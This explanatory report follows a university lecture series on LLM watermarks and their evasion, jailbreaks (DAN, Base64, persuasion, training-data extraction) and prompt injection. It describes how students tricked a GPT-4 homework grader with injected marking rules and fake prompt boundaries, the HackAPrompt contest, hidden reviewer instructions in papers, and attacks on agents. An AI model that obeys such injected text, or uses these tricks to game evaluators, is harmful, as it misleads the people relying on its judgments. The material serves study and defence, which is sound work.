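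This version breaks easily in real text, because deleting one word near the start shifts every later token from odd to even or back, which reverses the rest of the pattern. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, instead let the preceding token determine the split. Before each choice, the program uses that token to seed a random number generator, which assigns a fraction γ of the vocabulary to green and the rest to red. The program adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token as usual. The same preceding token always gives the same split, so changing one word affects only its own colour and that of the next.

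The push has a large effect only where more than one token is likely. With δ = 2, if a green and a red token each start at a probability of 0.5, the green one rises to 0.88. If the red token starts at 0.99 and the green one at 0.01, the red one is still chosen 93% of the time. This matters after a word like "Barack", where banning a red "Obama" would spoil the sentence.

To test a text, the checker needs the splitting rule but not the model. A writer who knows nothing of the colours will use about γT green tokens in a text of T tokens. If G is the actual number of green tokens, the test is

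z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.5, a text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green tokens by chance. If it contains 130, the numerator is 30 and the denominator is √50, or about 7.07, so z ≈ 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000. In their trial with 200-token texts from a small open model, 98.4% of the marked texts exceeded the threshold.

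The threshold controls only the false alarms. *BiMark* (2025) points out that misses depend on how predictable the text is. A model reciting a famous speech or writing a standard line of code has few choices for the watermark to shift. Repetition can cause false alarms, because a phrase that happens to be green counts again each time it appears. Counting each pair of tokens only once fixes this.

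### After rewriting

Lee notes that other researchers have tried to destroy watermarks. Paraphrasing weakens a watermark because it changes the words and therefore their colours, and Sadasivan and colleagues found that it could sharply reduce detection. They also showed that an outsider could learn enough of the rule to write text that the checker would wrongly attribute to the model.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues replied in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) that a paraphrase usually keeps some phrases of the original, and that these add up. If a text has a fraction ε more green tokens than chance would give, the checker needs about

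T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

tokens to reach a given z. In the example above, ε is 0.3, and a z of 4 takes about 180 tokens. If rewriting halves ε, the checker needs four times as many, about 710. In their experiment, volunteers rewrote marked text with the aim of removing the watermark, and the checker could still find it after 800 tokens on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. This is a good answer for essays and long articles, but not for a product review or a social media post.

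*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), which Lee also cites, proposes that companies store everything their models write and search this database for passages similar in meaning to the text in question. The theorem on the limits of detection does not apply to this method, because the search would work even if the model wrote exactly like a person. Sadasivan and colleagues object that storing users' conversations threatens their privacy. They add that if a teacher asks the chatbot to rephrase a student's essay, a near-copy enters the database, and a later search would implicate the student.

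Both remedies depend on the company that runs the model, and neither covers an unwatermarked model that people run on their own machines. Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company has added a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a model in commercial use, describes a test for red-green watermarks that needs no access to the rule. The tester asks the model to choose between words and varies both the text just before the choice and the text further back. A watermark would make the same word less likely after certain neighbouring words, whatever came earlier. The test works only if the model's choice is uncertain, and a model may show the same pattern without a watermark.

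## 17 May 2024: jailbreaking and prompt injection

The lecture's fourth question was how people trick language models. Lee divides prompt hacking into jailbreaking and prompt injection. Jailbreaking attacks the model itself to make it say something that no language model should say. Prompt injection attacks an application built on a model to make it neglect its job and do the wrong thing at the wrong time. The lecture slides compare jailbreaking to murder or arson, and prompt injection to bursting into song during class.

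Prompt injection is hard to filter because the output it produces, such as singing, can be harmless in itself. A check for harmful words, like the one Lee described on 10 May, might stop instructions for arson but would let through a sentence giving a student full marks. Chiang and colleagues note that most research on prompt hacking deals with plainly dangerous output and neglects sentences that do harm only in a particular setting.

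Other researchers distinguish the two terms differently. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) defines prompt injection as overriding a prompt's original instructions with user input, and jailbreaking as getting a model to do or say unintended things, so a single trick can be both.

### Talking GPT-4o out of a refusal

Lee tried four kinds of jailbreak on GPT-4o. The best known is role-play, in which the user asks the model to act as a character without rules, most famously DAN ("Do Anything Now"). According to *2024 Hung-yi Lee*, most such attempts fail.

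Jailbreak prompts had worked better a year earlier. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 that people had shared online since December 2022. The best succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. The new protection seems to have depended partly on exact wording, because changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%.

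Another trick is to write the request in a script the model handles less well. The student mentions phonetic symbols in the notes, probably zhuyin, which Taiwanese children learn before Chinese characters. Lee also gave GPT-4o conflicting instructions, such as to begin its answer with a phrase of eager agreement.

The last kind was persuasion. With GPT-4o's help, Lee made up a story that gives a good reason for getting rid of a stop sign in a quiet town. Lightning strikes the sign, and approaching cars then speed up instead of stopping. Lee probably borrowed the sign from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), whose test requests include one about tools for cutting down a stop sign.

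In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as appeals to authority or emotion. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using these techniques. Within ten trials, the rewritten requests succeeded more than 92% of the time against GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model. GPT-4 scored the replies for harm, and only those with the highest score counted as successes.

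### Why safety training fails

Wei and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. For example, the attacker can tell the model to begin its answer with an eager phrase. That instruction is harmless in itself, so the model follows it. A refusal would then be an unlikely continuation, so the model answers the request. When Wei and colleagues replaced the eager phrase with "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped giving harmful answers.

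The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request written in a code or an unusual script without having learned to refuse it. For example, GPT-4 answered some harmful requests written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters, digits and symbols.

Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. This is strong evidence that the ideas help attackers, but weaker evidence that they explain what goes wrong inside the model. Wei and colleagues present them as hypotheses, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the causes as poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports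 that attacks combining several techniques support the mismatched generalisation hypothesis. If competing objectives are part of the problem, a larger model will not solve it, because the conflict comes from what developers train the model to do.

### Text from the training data

Some jailbreakers want the model's training data, which may include private information. The student's notes list two approaches from the lecture. One uses a word game to get the model to output memorised text, and the other asks it to keep repeating a single word.

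Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, first found that ChatGPT seemed to have memorised almost nothing. They then discovered a prompt that made it drop its chatbot style and write like a model that had only been pre-trained. It copied training text 150 times as often as before. They identified the copies by comparing the output with nine terabytes of public web text. They recovered more than 10,000 examples for $200 in fees and estimated that further queries could yield over ten times as many.

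Training ChatGPT to act as an assistant had therefore hidden the memorised text without removing it. The trick did not work on any other commercial model the researchers tested. They gave OpenAI 90 days to fix the problem before they published.

### The AI teaching assistant

Lee illustrated prompt injection with the course's own AI teaching assistant, which consisted of GPT-4 and a marking prompt. The prompt contained instructions, criteria and a space for the student's work. In homework 2, students used AI to write an essay on whether AI will replace people in most areas of work. GPT-4 had to discuss the essay and then write "Final score" and a mark out of 10. A simple program searched the reply for that phrase and recorded the number.

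Students ran the marking themselves by pasting their work into a web page. If they were satisfied with the result, they submitted it to the teaching team as their grade. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, gave each student an allowance of $0.50 a day, enough for about 80 attempts at a two-week homework.

Chiang and colleagues had considered running the GPT-4 marking themselves after the deadline. But GPT-4's marks vary from run to run, so some students would have received lower marks than in their own tests, and human assistants would have had to handle complaints from a class of more than a thousand. The drawback of the system they chose was that students could try again until they got a lucky mark. About 150 students raised the varying marks in the end-of-term survey, and one compared the process to "spinning a slot machine."

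The team did not ban prompt hacking, because it considered the weaknesses of AI graders an important topic for the course. Of the 838 students who agreed to share their survey answers, 47% had tried hacking at least once and 44% had tried it in homework 2, more than the team had expected.

### One request, two results

One of Lee's slides shows a submission that consists only of a request for a score of 10 out of 10, with no essay. GPT-4 replies that the essay is only one sentence long and gives it 1 out of 10. But when Chiang and colleagues ran the same request 20 times, the average score was 8.5.

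Part of the explanation is chance, since the slide shows only one of many possible replies, but the scoring program probably matters more. GPT-4 sometimes repeated the student's request while rejecting it, and the program then recorded the 10 in the repeated phrase as the score. In one example, GPT-4 writes that it cannot give the mark and ends with "N/A", but the recorded score is 10. The average of 8.5 and the spread of the 20 scores would fit 17 tens and three zeros. The average therefore reflects the program's crude text search more than GPT-4's willingness to obey.

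Other submissions did change how GPT-4 marked the work. The table gives results for five submissions to homework 2.

| Submission | Average over 20 runs | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| A bare request for full marks | 8.5 | 0 and 10 |
| A new rule giving full marks to any essay with a certain Korean word | 3.6 | 0 and 10 |
| A request for GPT-4 to write a perfect essay itself | 6.3 | 0 and 10 |
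| Three solved maths problems and a rule that the better mark counts | 10 | 10 and 10 |
| A normal essay followed by a new marking rule | 94 | 94 and 94 |

The last student received a score of 94, though the maximum was 10. Another attempt shown on Lee's slides hid the score in a numerical code and asked GPT-4 what the code meant. GPT-4 replied with only the score, and Lee jokes in the caption that it could not resist the urge to decode.

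### Clearer boundaries and a second check

Many of these tricks worked because GPT-4 received the student's text and the teacher's instructions as one sequence of tokens and had no reliable way to separate them. For homework 9, a summary of a short lecture video, the team marked the boundaries of the student's text with one sentence before it and another after it. At the end of the prompt, the team again told GPT-4 to ignore any changes to the marking rules. These changes stopped the tricks in the table. At the end of the 17 May slides, Lee passes on the teaching assistants' message that successful prompt injection in homework 9 would be very difficult.

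Students still hacked the grader. One typed a near copy of the closing sentence into the submission, so that the text after it looked like part of the teacher's prompt. The student then added a rule giving 100 points for any summary. The summary "I love generative AI" received full marks. Marking the end of a submission with ordinary words doesn't stop someone who has read the prompt, because they can type the same words. Students told the team that the improved grader was "still ridiculously vulnerable". Chiang and colleagues give no success rate for homework 9, so it may still have been harder to hack than homework 2.

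The team also tested a way to detect hacking after the marking. It gave GPT-4 the submission, the first verdict and the marking criteria, and asked whether the student had tried to manipulate the result. It also asked GPT-4 to quote the suspicious passage, mark the work again and rate the creativity of the attempt from 0 to 2. This check flagged about 44% of students in homework 2 as hackers, the same share as in the survey. The match is encouraging but does not prove that the check flagged the right students, because missed hackers and false accusations could cancel out.

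The team left the marks unchanged because it had not told students about the check in advance. It also worried that publishing the second prompt would teach students how to attack that one too.

The 47% is weak evidence of how many students would cheat in another course. These students had chosen a course on generative AI, knew that a model would mark their work and faced no rule against hacking. Reported hacking also varied by academic background, at 51% in electrical engineering and computer science compared with 27% in Liberal Arts.

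### The contest and the later homeworks

Lee's slides also cite HackAPrompt, the 2023 contest that Schulhoff and colleagues organised. More than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts against three models, including ChatGPT. Each of the ten challenges was a small application, such as a translator, with a gap for the user's text. Contestants had to make the application reveal a secret key or print "I have been PWNED".

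The organisers believed their prompts were robust, but contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within days. The last one, which accepted only emojis, remained unsolved. Another challenge put a backslash before every character of the input, which made English hard for the model to read. Contestants got around this by writing in Chinese, where each character carries more meaning.

Only 7.7% of the prompts on the contest's practice site succeeded, but an attacker who can keep trying needs just one success. Schulhoff and colleagues conclude that defences written into the prompt do not work, and that prompt hacking may never be completely solvable. The course team had used some defence techniques from this paper when it revised its marking prompts.

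In later courses, students defended a model instead of attacking one. In *LLM Malicious Instruction Defense* (標, 董 and 林, 2025), they had to write a defence prompt of under 1,000 tokens for a model that was supposed to translate everything into traditional Chinese. The teaching assistants then tried ten attacks, two of them secret, to make the model print the contest's phrase. A defence passed if the exact phrase did not appear, so a model that refused to translate anything would have passed every time.

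董 and colleagues closed this loophole in spring 2026. Their version had 14 attacks, four of them secret. Students earned half of the marks for keeping the phrase out of the model's replies and half for making sure the model still did its task, which was to put every reply between two tags. They therefore faced a small version of the conflict between helpfulness and safety from lecture 8. Real defence is harder, because a developer does not know in advance which sentence an attacker wants. In both homeworks, the hints suggest telling the model not to write the phrase.

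### Instructions hidden in research papers

According to The Japan Times, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found in July 2025 that 17 academic papers from 14 universities in eight countries contained instructions to AI reviewers in white text or tiny fonts. Such instructions can work because some reviewers give the papers to a chatbot. Students in Lee's course attacked a grader that they ran themselves, whereas these reviewers run the model and may not know that the paper contains an attack. Researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection.

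*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 such papers. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with four major strengths and a few trivial faults. Many of the instructions had identical wording, which suggests that authors copied from each other. The true number of papers may be higher, since authors could delete the instructions before making their papers public.

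One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Elsevier forbids AI in peer review, while Springer Nature allows limited use if reviewers disclose it. Lin rejects the defence because a fair trap would request something that does not help the author, such as a review of a different paper, whereas all 18 papers contained requests that did.

The effect depends on how the reviewer uses the chatbot. Lin cites research in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own test the hidden instructions made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Lin suggests that journals compare the text stored in a file with the text visible in an image of the page. This would expose white text, but not an instruction printed normally in a long appendix.

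### Models and agents in 2026

Prompt injection can do more damage when the application is an agent, a system in which a model uses tools to take actions such as sending emails or running code. A hostile instruction on a web page can then lead to a harmful action as well as a wrong answer.

Current models resist most individual attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if it both caused a harmful action and concealed it. About 3% succeeded, ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% by model. Robustness depended more on the model's family and training than on its general ability.

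OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol show a similar gap between resisting most attacks and resisting all of them. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones. If each indirect attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but even a low failure rate matters for an agent that reads thousands of web pages.

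Finished products can be much weaker. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports on a review of 100 agents already in use, only 11% of which withstood a single hostile document. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that in July, four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more injection attacks left them easier to hijack. One possible reason is that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same trick thousands of times. This would fit Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation, since an agent that has seen one trick in many wordings may still have no defence against a different one.
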